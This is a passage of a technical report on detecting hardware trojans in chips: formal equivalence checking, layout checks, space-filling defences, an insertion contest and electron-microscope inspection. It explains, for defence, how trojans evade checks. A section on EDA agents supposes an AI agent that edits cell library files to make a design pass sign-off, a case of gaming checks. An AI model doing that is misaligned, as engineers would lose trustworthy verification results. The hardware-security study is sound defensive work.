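The checker then uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of 0 and 1 that make a logical formula true, to search for an input to the miter that makes z equal 1. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), a paper on such solvers, explains that the solver either returns an input that distinguishes the circuits or proves them equivalent by showing that no such input exists.

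### A worked example

Suppose the RTL code specifies f = a AND b, and the netlist contains

t = a AND b AND c AND d,

g = (a AND b) XOR t.

The netlist's output g equals f except when a, b, c and d are all 1, where f is 1 and g is 0. A random test therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of exposing the difference, and 16 random tests miss it about 36 per cent of the time.

The solver works backwards from z = f XOR g = 1. It might first guess that f is 0. Then a AND b is 0, and g must be 1 to differ from f, which requires t to be 1. But t can be 1 only if a and b are both 1, which contradicts the guess. The solver then sets f to 1, so a and b are 1 and g must be 0. That again requires t to be 1, so c and d are 1 as well, and the solver has found the input.

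If the trigger were 64 bits wide, random tests would need about 2^64 tries. The solver's argument would be almost the same, but t = 1 would fix 64 inputs. If the netlist had no trojan, g would be a AND b, and both guesses would lead to contradictions, which together would prove equivalence.

### How the method scales

In the worst case, the solver's work can double with every added input. Real comparisons are usually much easier because the two circuits have much in common. *ReVEAL* (2025), a paper on verifying multipliers, describes SAT sweeping, which uses this similarity. The checker simulates both circuits, notes which internal signals seem to match, and has the solver prove each match, working from the inputs towards the outputs. It merges the signals it has proved equal, which leaves less logic for later proofs. Cutting the chip at its registers also helps because it creates small comparisons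 that many machines can work on at the same time.

*Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes of slow proofs. Synthesis may restructure the logic so much that few internal signals match. Arithmetic and encryption circuits also contain long chains of XOR gates, which solvers handle badly because they need both inputs to determine an XOR gate's output, whereas a single 0 settles the output of an AND gate.

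The number of circuit comparisons that finish depends heavily on the solver. Zhu and colleagues tried five solvers on one collection of circuit pairs, and the weakest finished 373 comparisons while the strongest finished 1,735. Their own method, which keeps matching parts of the two circuits aligned and treats XOR chains as linear equations, raised the weakest solver's total to 996. It did not change the strongest solver's total, but it made that solver about three times faster by a measure that penalises unfinished cases.

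*ReVEAL* uses a graph neural network to predict which standard structure a multiplier follows. A solver then tries to prove the multiplier equivalent to a verified template with that structure. A wrong prediction can waste time, but it cannot make a faulty multiplier pass.

Sometimes the solver runs out of time and the checker reports a comparison as unresolved. Engineers with a deadline may simulate that block instead, but simulation can easily miss a trigger that depends on many signals. It is safer to rerun synthesis with less aggressive optimization until the proof succeeds. Memories and analog blocks need separate checks, because the checker usually treats them as black boxes and compares only the logic around them.

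### When synthesis moves the registers

Synthesis software can make a circuit faster or smaller by moving registers across gates. This is called retiming. Suppose registers a and b feed an AND gate. The software can move the gate in front of the registers and store its result in a single register, c. The circuit's outputs stay the same, but no register in the RTL code corresponds to c.

The checker now has to find a relation R between the two sets of registers, in this case c = a AND b, and prove three things about it:

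- R holds when the circuits start.
- If R holds in one clock cycle, it holds in the next.
- Whenever R holds, the outputs agree.

If retiming was the only change, software can reconstruct R quickly. Seufert and Scholl (2026) explain in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* that checking such a relation is coNP-complete, as is ordinary equivalence checking. Comparing circuits whose registers have changed arbitrarily is PSPACE-complete, which theorists believe is much harder. A difference might appear only after a very long sequence of inputs, so the solver cannot prove the circuits equivalent by checking one cycle from matching registers. The problem is also PSPACE-complete when retiming repeatedly alternates with changes to the logic.

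Their tool proved all 21 test circuits equivalent after retiming alone. One of them, a bridge to a PCI bus, took less than three minutes. After synthesis had also rewritten that circuit's logic, neither their tool nor the established checker in ABC, an open-source package, could finish the proof within an hour and 4 GB of memory.

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding retiming in the blocks that matter most to security. Elsewhere, it can save the netlist after each round of optimisation and prove each version equivalent to the one before. Together, these proofs show that the final netlist is equivalent to the RTL code, so nobody has to trust the intermediate netlists.

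### From the netlist to the layout file

A layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check derives a circuit from the shapes in a layout. The software recognises a transistor where a strip of gate material crosses an active region of silicon, and traces the metal shapes and the connections between layers to find each wire. It then replaces every standard cell in the netlist with its transistors and checks that the netlist and the extracted circuit contain the same devices with the same connections.

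If someone puts an extra cell in a gap beside the privilege check and connects it to the mode bit, the extracted circuit will contain transistors that match nothing in the netlist, and the wire from the mode bit will have an extra connection. In this respect LVS is stricter than equivalence checking, because it would reject an added circuit even if the logic stayed the same.

Design-rule checks, or DRC, test the shapes against the foundry's limits on width, spacing and overlap. A rule might require at least 20 nanometres between two wires in a certain layer. DRC does not check what the wires are for, but LVS depends on its result, because wires that are too close may fuse during manufacture and give the chip a connection that the extracted circuit lacks.

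The three checks form a chain only if they use the same files. After synthesis, the layout software adds buffers, builds the network that distributes the clock and replaces some cells with stronger ones. If engineers prove the synthesis netlist equivalent to the RTL code but give LVS a later netlist, a trojan added between the two can escape both checks. The final equivalence check therefore has to use the netlist that goes into LVS, and LVS has to read the layout file that goes to the foundry.

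The cell library may leave another gap. An equivalence checker reads a logical description of each cell, while LVS reads a list of its transistors. If the transistors of an "AND gate" do something extra, both checks can pass, so engineers have to compare the two descriptions of every cell. A library is small enough to check this way, and the company can reuse the result on later chips.

Simulation does not replace the equivalence proof. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu (2026) used a language-model agent to take small RISC-V processors from generated RTL code to finished layouts. Four runs took just over two and a half hours and cost $9.80 in model access. The designs passed all 40 standard tests in simulations of both the RTL code and the routed netlist. As with VerCore, these tests would probably have missed a trojan with a rare trigger. An equivalence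 proof would have exposed such a trojan if it had been added after the RTL code was written.

### Trojans in undefined behaviour

A trojan already in the RTL code passes all three checks. An equivalence check could expose it only with an independent, complete model of what the block should do. Such models are generally unavailable except for certain critical blocks, according to Hallman, Landoll and colleagues in *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance*.

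A trojan can also hide in behaviour that the specification leaves undefined. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems* (Fern, San and Cheng, 2017) gives the example of a small module with a two-bit control input. Three of the input's four values select an operation on some data. The code marks the result for the fourth as "x", or "don't care", which lets synthesis software use whatever result makes the circuit smallest. The software could instead make the module output a secret key, and an equivalence checker would normally accept this because the code allows any result for that input.

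Synthesis can also introduce undefined behaviour. A controller with five states needs three bits to encode them, which leaves three codes unused. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) warns that synthesis tools may add don't-care transitions or change the controller's structure, so its method searches the netlist for these transitions.

Fern and colleagues use a solver to find this kind of trojan. An engineer lists each signal x whose value should not matter, together with the condition C under which it should not matter. The data lines of an idle bus are one example. The solver then compares the circuit with itself, using two different values of x:

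C AND [f(x₀) XOR f(x₁)].

If any input makes this expression true, x affects the circuit at a time when it should have no effect.

They tried the method on two designs with trojans. In the first, a simple adder, the trojan received secret data over the bus during idle cycles and stored it in an unused part of a register. The solver found that the supposedly idle data lines could affect what the adder returned. The second design was a serial port, and its trojan let an unauthorised part of the chip change the port's settings. This trojan added the equivalent of seven small gates to the design's 5,829. The method found both trojans, raised no false alarms on the clean versions, and took less than nine seconds on the larger design.

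A variant built on ordinary equivalence checking found the first trojan but could not analyse the serial port, which stores bus signals in registers before using them. Comparing those registers flagged harmless differences, while comparing only the port's outputs missed the trojan. Fern and colleagues suggest checking several clock cycles together. They acknowledge that their list of signals and conditions is far from complete, so the method can miss a trojan in undefined behaviour that the list omits.

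For a small, important block, it is simpler to leave nothing undefined. If the code sets the output to zero for the fourth value of the two-bit control input, an equivalence checker will reject a netlist that outputs the key for that value. The circuit may become slightly larger, which is acceptable in something like a privilege check.

### Logically equivalent trojans

Even fully specified code leaves some freedom inside the circuit. For example, the way a circuit computes two internal wires may prevent both from being 1 in normal operation. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares*, built trojans that respond only to such normally impossible combinations. The altered circuit is logically equivalent to the original, so the equivalence checker correctly passes it.

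To activate the trojan, the attacker runs the chip's clock too fast, so that one register stores a wrong value and the impossible combination appears. The circuit can then leak secret data. The attacker must control the clock, which limits the danger for a chip in a guarded building but not for one in the attacker's hands. Hu and colleagues found that synthesis software sometimes removes the trojan as redundant logic but may also leave it in place.

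In another version, the added circuit acts when a wire's value cannot affect any output. It causes extra switching, which can waste power or reveal a secret through the chip's power consumption. Equivalence checking compares only logical values, so it cannot detect such a leak. A proof that pairs every register does show that each operation takes the same number of clock cycles in both designs, but it does not rule out small differences in delay within a cycle.

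The checks can also miss analog effects. LVS confirms which points a wire connects, and usually the size of each transistor, but not whether the wire is wide enough to last. A wire can satisfy the minimum-width rule and still wear out early under a heavy current, so sign-off needs separate electrical checks. An analog circuit like A2's would cause an LVS mismatch if somebody added it only to the designer's layout. But it could pass if somebody hid it inside a library cell with a matching transistor list and a logical description that left it out.

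### One vendor for the design and the checks

Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust*, a company article about products announced in July 2026, argues for letting agents check their own work. Siemens' established, deterministic engines check each decision an agent makes before the next step begins. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* recommends deterministic checkers that work the same way.

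A deterministic checking engine is a good defence against a model's ordinary mistakes, since LVS will flag a short circuit however persuasively the model explains it. But the engine's result depends on the files and settings it is given. If someone changes the required spacing from 20 to 10 nanometres, the engine will pass wires that are 12 nanometres apart.

The tampered sign-off rules that *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* warns about include DRC files, and the survey also lists an agent, DRC-Coder, that writes design-rule checking code. Tampering with DRC rules mostly leads to faulty or short-lived chips. Other settings can hide added logic:

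| File or setting | Legitimate use | What a false entry could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions in the equivalence check | Holding a test mode off | A trojan that acts only when the assumption is false |
| List of black boxes | Leaving out memories and analog blocks | Any logic inside a listed block |
| LVS rules | Recognising devices and ignoring harmless ones | Extra transistors |
| DRC rules | Enforcing the foundry's limits | Shapes that print badly or wear out early |
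| Cell library | Describing what each cell does | A cell that does more than its description |

In the worked example, one false assumption in the setup file would make the check pass. If the file specifies that c is always 0, then t is always 0 and g always equals f, so the solver returns a valid proof that the circuits match under that assumption.

In a Siemens demonstration, an engineer asks an agent to characterise cell libraries, which means producing the files that describe how cells behave under different conditions, and to fix any problems overnight without asking questions. Later checks rely on these files, so an agent that can edit them while trying to get a design through sign-off could hide a failure by changing the library. This could happen without an attacker if the agent's training had rewarded passing results. Siemens says its system includes NVIDIA software for security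 and auditing, which should help people trace such a change afterwards.

A company can reduce the risk by getting the rule files directly from the foundry and giving agents read-only access to them. The engineers responsible for sign-off should write the setup files themselves and review every assumption, black box and waiver. They can also test the checks by adding a few deliberate errors, such as a changed gate and two wires that are too close together, and confirming that the checks detect each one. This will expose a rule that someone has switched off everywhere, but probably not an exception for one small area of the chip.

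### Independent checkers and proof certificates

Equivalence checkers have bugs too. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial products that compare RTL code with programs in SystemC, a language based on C++. They generated small programs with known results and compared each one with a trivial circuit that produced the same result. They found 16 bugs, and the vendors confirmed 12. Seven of the confirmed bugs made a checker report that a circuit and a program were equivalent when they were not. In one case, the circuit output the hexadecimal value FF00 and the program produced 0100.

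Pardalos and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such a bug to get malicious code through verification. Their results do not give an error rate for checkers that compare RTL code with netlists, because those checkers do a different job. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the vendors have since fixed the bugs, and expresses less certainty that errors in verification tools are a serious danger in practice. An accidental bug would have to coincide with a faulty part of the design to do any harm, but an attacker who knew about the bug could arrange that coincidence.

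The easiest remedy is to run a second vendor's checker. Competing commercial checkers exist, and *EquivFusion* (2026) names ABC and Yosys EQY as open-source options. The second checker should have its own setup file, since two programs that share a false assumption will make the same error. Some checkers also use hints from the synthesis tool about how it renamed or moved registers. These hints are safe only if the checker proves them, and another vendor's checker may take longer without them. Lööw notes that tools can interpret Verilog in subtly different ways, so disagreements between the checkers will often be false alarms.

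Another remedy is a proof certificate, a record that lets a separate program verify the result without repeating the search. For ordinary equivalence checking, many SAT solvers can write out the steps that led to a contradiction. For retimed circuits, Seufert and Scholl's tool outputs the relation between the registers, and the checking program confirms the three conditions. Checking took less than ten seconds for all but three of their certificates, and seven and a half minutes for the slowest. Seufert and Scholl know of no other dedicated equivalence checker that produces certificates.

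A certificate covers only the formula the solver received. If the software misread the Verilog or added a false assumption while building the formula, the conclusion about the chip can be wrong even if the certificate is valid. Whoever verifies the certificate should therefore rebuild the formula from the original files, preferably with different software.

### Formally verified synthesis and Wheeler's method

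Engineers can also prove the synthesis software itself correct. Lööw's Lutsig translates a subset of Verilog into netlists for FPGAs, chips that customers configure after manufacture. A proof in the theorem-proving program HOL4 shows that Lutsig's main steps preserve the circuit's behaviour. An unverified program does the last step, fitting the logic into the FPGA's lookup tables, and a SAT solver helps to prove each result correct. HOL4 reconstructs the proof from the solver's output, so users do not have to trust either the unverified program or the solver.

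Lutsig is still far from producing a commercial chip. It handles only one module at a time, lacks common Verilog features, and leaves placement and routing unverified. It needed 32 lookup tables for a simple filter, compared with a commercial tool's 29, and 1,087 for a small generated program, compared with the commercial tool's 59.

Undefined behaviour remains a problem even with Lutsig, whose proof guarantees only that the netlist matches the code for some choice of the undefined bits. A choice that leaks a secret could satisfy the theorem. Lutsig fills undefined bits with constants, so it would not introduce such a leak, but guaranteeing this would require a stronger theorem or code that leaves nothing undefined.

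*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes how to test a compiler against a second, unrelated compiler. This method is more useful for the checking software than for the chip. An equivalence checker is an ordinary program, so a company can test the compiler that built it. The company needs the checker's source code, which it can get for ABC but probably not for a commercial checker. The test will not find a backdoor in that source code, because an uncompromised compiler would translate the backdoor faithfully.

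## Checking where a finished layout leaves room for added circuits

The proofs that a layout matches its RTL code apply only to the file the design company checked. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) warns that an insider or anyone who intercepts the file can still alter it afterwards. Most useful trojans need free space, although some changes, such as swapping one standard cell for another, do not. A designer can therefore measure how much room the layout leaves and reduce it before sending the file.

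### Empty sites, free tracks and timing slack

An added circuit needs space for its gates, a path for its wires, and enough timing slack that the chip still works at full speed.

Standard cells sit on a grid of placement sites, and each cell occupies one or more sites. Cells usually fill only 60 to 70 per cent of the sites, to give the routing software some flexibility. Trippel and colleagues group empty sites that share an edge and record the size of each group. They count a site as empty if it holds only a filler cell, because an attacker can remove fillers without changing what the chip does. A trojan that fits into one group is easier to connect than one spread over several, because it needs only short internal wires.

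A2, the analog trojan, needs 20 placement sites. A digital trojan that raises a program's privileges needs 342, and one that leaks an encryption key needs 2,553. In a common 45-nanometre library, 20 sites cover about 5.3 square micrometres, or 1/3,800 of the area of a small block 140 micrometres across.

Wires run along parallel tracks in each metal layer, and a free track is a stretch with no wire in it. The trojan also needs an exposed stretch of the wire it attacks, such as the one from the mode bit in the privilege check. Trippel and colleagues calculate how much of that wire its neighbours block:

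blockage = 2/3 × (share blocked within its own layer) + 1/3 × (share blocked above and below).

The weights reflect that four of a wire's six sides lie in its own layer. If other wires block 60 per cent of those sides and 90 per cent of the top and bottom, the weighted blockage is 70 per cent, and an attacker can use the remaining 30 per cent.

Timing slack is the time left over when a signal arrives before its deadline. If the clock cycle is 1,000 picoseconds and a path takes 960, the slack is 40 picoseconds. Attaching a trojan to the path slows it slightly, and if the added delay exceeds the slack, the chip may fail at full speed and expose the trojan. Sign-off software already calculates the slack of every path it analyses, so the designer only has to look up the paths through sensitive signals. Trippel and colleagues use a rougher substitute, the distance from each gap to the sensitive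 wire.

Researchers made 60 layouts of one processor, varying how tightly the cells were packed, the clock rate and how fast signals had to switch. Tighter packing did the most to reduce the room for added circuits, but large gaps remained even at 90 per cent density. The other two settings helped only a little. Analysing a layout took between 38 seconds and 18 minutes, so a company could easily check every version.

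### A2 and the guard wires proposed against it

A2 dates from 2016 and adds only two cells, the capacitor and a logic gate. Its trigger depends on how quickly a program repeats the chosen operation. Suppose each repetition raises the capacitor's voltage by d, and the charge then leaks away with time constant τ. If the repetitions are t seconds apart, the voltage climbs towards

V = d / (1 − e^(−t/τ)).

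If d is 0.05 volts and the trigger's threshold is 0.5 volts (both invented figures), the trigger fires only if t is less than about 0.105τ. A program that repeats the operation more slowly will never fire it, however long it runs.

A gate-level simulator treats each wire as 0 or 1, so it cannot represent the partly charged capacitor in the A2 trojan. Formal tools look for unexplained registers, but A2 stores its count as charge on that capacitor. An analog simulator could model the capacitor but is far too slow for a whole processor. Even a fast enough simulator would not find the trojan in the designer's own file, because the file does not contain it.

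Because A2 fits almost anywhere, *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) protects the wires it would attack. An engineer marks the sensitive signals in the RTL code, and software adds the signals that feed them, up to two gates back. The software lays out the wires for these signals first and surrounds them with guard wires that have no other function. In a test chip, the guard wires blocked every exposed surface of the wires carrying a processor's privilege signal, an encryption key and a signal indicating that a calculation had finished. Filling 95 per cent of the placement sites instead of adding guard wires made the attacks harder but did not prevent them.

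The attacker could tamper with the guard wires too, so they have to be easy to test. A deleted wire no longer conducts, and a moved one interferes differently with the signal it was guarding. The hardest change to detect is a small detour that leaves the guard wire connected but exposes the signal underneath. In the lowest metal layers of the 45-nanometre process, the smallest possible detour adds 0.28 micrometres to the wire. The extra delay is

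0.28 µm × √3.9 / (speed of light) ≈ 1.8 femtoseconds,

where 3.9 describes the insulation around the wire. Laser-driven laboratory equipment can send a pulse down a wire and time its reflection to within about 2.6 femtoseconds. One measurement is therefore too coarse, but according to Trippel and colleagues' simulations, averaging 24 gives 99 per cent confidence in every layer. They did not try this on an altered chip.

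The guard wires increase power use and reduce speed by less than 1 per cent. Their main limitation is that the engineer must list the signals to protect, so an attacker can use any sensitive wire missing from the list. Trippel and colleagues also assume that an attacker has too little time to rearrange much of the layout without delaying production.

### The 7-nanometre contest

In the 2024 preprint *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues tested how much an attacker can rearrange a finished layout. They ran a contest in 2023 on layouts of six encryption and hashing circuits in ASAP7, the academic design kit that Verkor used for VerCore. Fourteen defending teams registered and four qualified, with 23 designers spending an estimated 3,240 hours. Three attackers spent about 1,080 hours.

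The defenders had to preserve every circuit's function, meet its timing requirements and follow all manufacturing rules. The organisers banned filler cells and spare cells, which would have given defenders an easy defence and attackers an easy target. About half of the roughly 500 submissions broke at least one rule.

All four teams shrank the layouts and shifted cells to break up the gaps. Three teams also inserted buffers, which are gates that strengthen a signal without changing it. Team A added logic locking, which makes part of the circuit depend on a secret key, and routed some wires along longer paths to use up free tracks. Team B, the winner, used a statistical method called Bayesian optimisation to tune the layout software's settings automatically.

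The attackers had 36 small trojans, six for each circuit. Each trojan had 25 to 46 cells and leaked data, caused faults or wasted power. The attackers inserted the trojans with the tools that chip companies use for late corrections. In the most aggressive mode, the software first removed unneeded buffers and shrank oversized gates, then moved existing cells if necessary, which undid part of the defenders' work. A run took tens of minutes, so the production schedule is less of an obstacle to attackers than Trippel and colleagues assumed.

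Cells filled only 52.5 per cent of the original layout for a cipher called CAST, and its gaps of 20 or more connected sites totalled 147,359 sites. Team B, one of the defending teams, removed every such gap. The attackers' two gentler modes then failed on this layout, but the aggressive mode inserted a data-leaking trojan without breaking any manufacturing rules.

That was the exception during the contest. The aggressive mode could fit every trojan into every layout, but nearly always with errors that would have needed repair before manufacture. Afterwards the attackers improved their software and tried all 36 trojans again on the top three teams' layouts, 108 trials in all:

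| Result | Contest software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted automatically with no violations | 1 of 108 | 18 of 108 |
| Free of violations if manual repairs are included | about 45% | about 84% |

The 84 per cent figure depends on Knechtel and colleagues' judgement of which errors an engineer could fix by hand. They consider a layout with more than 30 rule violations too difficult. The fully automatic rate is 17 per cent, which is still a problem for defenders because an attacker needs only one working trojan.

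Team B's layouts had been the best defended in the contest, but the improved software made its largest gain on them, with nine clean insertions out of 36. A layout that resists one attack program may therefore still be vulnerable to another. The results also contradict earlier claims that a trojan cannot fit once a layout is full enough.

The contest made the attackers' task somewhat easier by giving them the timing requirements and a list of sensitive registers, which a real attacker at a foundry might have to work out from the layout. Nobody manufactured the chips, and the attackers did not design the trojans to escape later tests. The contest therefore measured whether attackers could insert a trojan, which is easier than inserting one that stays hidden.

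### What the defences cost

The oldest defence is to fill the gaps. Ordinary filler is useless because an attacker can delete it, so the gaps have to be filled with working circuitry whose removal a test would reveal. Filling every site this way leaves too little freedom to route the wires, so the filling can be concentrated near the sensitive signals instead. Trippel and colleagues still found tens to thousands of ways to insert a trojan in layouts filled like this.

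Filling with buffers also uses power. *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, 2025) collects figures for earlier methods. ASSURER increased total power by 2 to 14 per cent. SALSy, a security-aware layout method from some of the same researchers, increased leakage power by 1.6 to 18.8 per cent and switching power usually by less than 3 per cent. SALSy was the first method of this kind tested in a manufactured chip.

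The newer method from Eslami and colleagues avoids extra cells. It first makes the layout as small as timing allows, then moves cells sideways, or occasionally up or down a row, until no gap of 20 sites remains. On twelve small circuits, it moved at most 58 cells per circuit and worsened a combined score for power, speed, area and rule violations by 0.13 per cent on average. These effects are small enough for the method to be used on any chip. But Eslami and colleagues did not try to insert a trojan, and Team B's CAST layout also had no gap of that size.

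*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines filling with logic locking. A locked gate might act as AND if its key bit is 0 and as NAND if the bit is 1. The company loads the key after manufacture, so the foundry cannot tell whether a given wire carries a signal or its opposite. An attacker who finds the mode bit would not know which value means "privileged". Locks are also harder to remove than buffers, because the circuit stops working without them. However, the chip needs protected memory for the key, and the locks provide little protection if the foundry learns the key.

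Wang and colleagues tested the locks against MuxLink, a program that uses machine learning to guess keys. On most circuits, about half the bits it guessed were right, no better than chance. On an older locking scheme, it got between 69 and 98 per cent right.

They then tried to insert nine of the contest's trojans, using the contest's original software. One version of TroLLoc made seven of the trojans harder to insert, and four of those impractical. The other version made eight harder to insert, and six of those impractical. Nobody appears to have tried the attackers' improved software on either version.

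TroLLoc puts its locks in empty space, so the area they need is easy to overlook. Many of the layouts Wang and colleagues started with were only half full. The figures for one circuit, Camellia, imply an area of about 17,900 square micrometres, while Eslami and colleagues fitted the same circuit into about 10,100. A company that has already shrunk its layout would have to enlarge it again to make room for the locks.

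| Defence | Area | Power | Speed | Evidence against trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling with buffers (ASSURER, SALSy) | Uses existing gaps | Total up 2–14% (ASSURER); leakage up 1.6–18.8% (SALSy) | No figure given | Contest attackers removed many buffers |
| Shrinking and shifting cells (Eslami and colleagues) | Almost no change after shrinking | Almost no change | Meets the original target | No insertion attempted |
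| Locking and filling (Wang and colleagues) | Fills gaps that shrinking would remove | Up about 18% | 0.5–1.4% slower on average, 3.1% at worst | Four or six of nine trojans impractical |
| Guard wires (Trippel and colleagues) | No extra cells; about 1% more wiring for a few signals | Up less than 1% | Less than 1% slower | No exposed surface left on the listed wires |

For most companies, the obvious first step is to shrink the layout and shift cells, since this costs almost nothing and a smaller chip is cheaper to make. Guard wires make sense for a few signals, such as the mode bit, if someone will test the wires on the finished chips. An 18 per cent increase in power is hard to justify for a whole AI processor but may be acceptable for the small block that stores its keys.

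### Room inside the cell library

None of these measurements includes space inside the cells. *LIB-TRAP* (Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a foundry that gives its customer a tampered cell library, in which one buffer contains an extra transistor that is permanently switched off. The customer designs the chip with this buffer, and the foundry later replaces some copies with an active version, so the trojan could fit even in a completely full layout.

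Dharavath and colleagues tested whether four kinds of machine-learning classifier could recognise affected designs from their size, power and timing. Accuracy was 24 to 40 per cent, which they take as a sign of how well the trojan is hidden. But the classifiers had only two answers to choose from, so one that was right 24 per cent of the time would be right 76 per cent of the time if its answers were reversed. The low scores may have more to do with the data, which came from variants of just three circuits.

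Dharavath and colleagues recommend screening the library by comparing each cell's circuit diagram with its layout and measuring its behaviour again with trusted tools, but they did not test this. The screening takes engineering time but adds nothing to the chip's area, power or delay. If the foundry supplies both the diagram and the layout, the two can match because both contain the extra transistor. The check that a cell's transistors agree with its logical description would also pass, because the dormant cell behaves as a buffer. An engineer therefore has to work out why each transistor is there, which is feasible for a library of standard cells.

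### Do layouts optimised by machine learning leave more room?

None of these studies compares layouts from a placement model with equally well-optimised conventional ones. The closest evidence is from Team B, whose statistical tuning produced the layouts that were hardest to attack during the contest. However, the team was trying to win a security contest, while commercial tuning is usually for speed, power and area.

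Optimising for area should leave less room for added circuits if the block's outline shrinks along with its cells, but more if the outline stays the same. Suppose cells fill 70 per cent of a block with a fixed outline, and a model reduces their total area by 13 per cent, about the saving OpenAI reported for Jalapeño's vector unit. The cells then fill 61 per cent of the block, and the empty share grows from 30 to 39 per cent.

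AlphaChip's reward penalises crowded cells and wiring, which is another reason to expect more room for an attacker's additions. A model that improves timing may also leave more slack on sensitive paths, unless the tools then use that slack to save power. On the other hand, an automatic tuner may leave less room, because it can keep tightening a layout overnight, while engineers with a deadline often stop before the layout is as tight as it could be.

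Researchers could settle the question by giving the same netlist, cell library, clock rate and computing budget to a placement model and a conventional flow, and producing perhaps 20 layouts with each. In one round both would keep a fixed outline, and in another they could shrink it. The researchers would measure the connected gaps, the blockage around sensitive wires and the slack, then run the same attack software on every layout and count the insertions that cause no violations. The conventional flow would need to be a good one. Eslami and colleagues' layouts had only one to 15 gaps of 20 sites before any security step, so a comparison with the contest's deliberately loose starting layouts would make the model look better than it is.

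Knechtel and colleagues have promised to release their trojans, attack software and scoring scripts, which would provide much of what the experiment needs. The contest circuits are less suitable because they consist of standard cells, and AlphaChip mainly places large memories. The researchers would need a design with plenty of memory, such as part of an AI processor. They could also add a penalty for exploitable gaps to the model's reward and see whether it learns to leave fewer gaps without making the chip slower.

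## Comparing the manufactured chip with its layout under a microscope

A tightly packed layout makes a trojan harder to insert, but checking that the foundry built what the designer sent requires examining the chip itself. Its features are too small for an ordinary microscope, so inspectors use a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and records how bright each point appears. The inspection destroys the chip, and inspectors need the designer's own copy of the layout file as the golden reference, the trusted version they compare the chip against.

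Chip makers and government laboratories have done this kind of work for years but have published little of it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) described a complete inspection of four chips and released the images, simplified layout files and software.

### From a packaged chip to a map of its cells

The standard cells are at the bottom of a chip, underneath the wiring. Reaching them from the front would require stripping off every metal layer, so Puschner and colleagues worked from the back. They milled away most of the silicon with a computer-controlled cutter, dissolved more of it with choline hydroxide, and photographed the undersides of the cells. In these images the silicon is dark and the insulating trenches between transistors are grey. The bright dots are vias, small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wires above.

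One photograph covers a tiny area, so an inspection requires several thousand. Neighbouring photographs overlap by 10 per cent, and stitching software joins them by matching the overlaps.

A program then reads the position, size and type of every cell from the layout file and lines them up with the image. Because the image is taken from the back of the chip, it is mirrored, and the researchers had to flip and rotate it until the pattern of filler cells matched the file. Small stitching errors had also distorted the image into a slight trapezoid. The researchers corrected this with a perspective transformation, which works like straightening a photograph of a page taken at an angle.

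The program can now cut out a picture of each cell and look up what should be there. Where the file lists a filler cell, the program searches for vias, which only working cells should have. Everywhere else, it compares the picture with a reference picture of the same type of cell and flags a poor match. If several types look similar, it then compares just the vias.

The program uses the first cell of each type it finds on the chip under inspection as the reference picture, so the inspector doesn't need a trojan-free chip. In an earlier method, Asadizanjani and Tehranipoor compared quick, low-quality images with pictures of a trojan-free ("golden") chip that they had thinned in the same way. When the chip serves as its own reference, a change to every copy of a cell will look normal. An inspector who suspects a tampered cell library should instead take the reference from a screened copy of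 the library's geometry.

Only the microscopy and the chemistry require a laboratory. Walendy, e7p and Becker point out in *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk about the project, that ordinary computers can process the images.

### Forty changes in 3.4 million cells

The four chips came from 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes, where a smaller number means a newer process with finer features. The researchers could not add trojans to chips that had already been made. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, altered the layout files instead, and his colleagues searched for the differences without knowing where they were.

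Each file differed from its chip in ten places. According to Puschner and colleagues' description of the data set, four of the changes involved filler cells and six involved working cells. The filler changes imitate an attacker who adds a cell in an empty spot, and the other six imitate one who swaps a cell for another of the same size. The results were:

| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Imaging | Analysis |
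|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells. The three they missed were all swapped cells on the 28-nanometre chip. They found every added cell, which is encouraging because most useful trojans need extra circuitry.

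There were 517 false alarms, or about one per 6,600 cells, partly because debris or dust affected 161 cells. Ruhr University Bochum notes that on the 28-nanometre chip, one speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells. These alarms are easy to settle because a reviewer only has to decide whether two pictures show the same cell, which is much quicker than working out why a piece of RTL code exists.

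Finding a single altered cell is enough to expose a trojan. Suppose the program misses half of all swapped cells, as it did at 28 nanometres, and the misses are independent. A trojan that needs ten swaps would then escape detection about once in 1,000 inspections. However, the researchers made their changes at random positions, while an attacker would choose the swaps hardest to see.

### Cells that look alike

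In 2023 the researchers hoped that a cleaner room, a microscope designed for chips and perhaps machine learning would let them catch the changes they had missed. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (March 2026) re-examined the same images to find out whether the problem was picture quality or whether some cells are too similar to tell apart in any picture of this kind.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a clean model of each type of cell. They sampled 50 copies, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, so dust on one copy had no effect. They then compared every pair of types that had the same width but did different jobs, using the score

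similarity = vias in matching positions / all distinct vias in the two cells.

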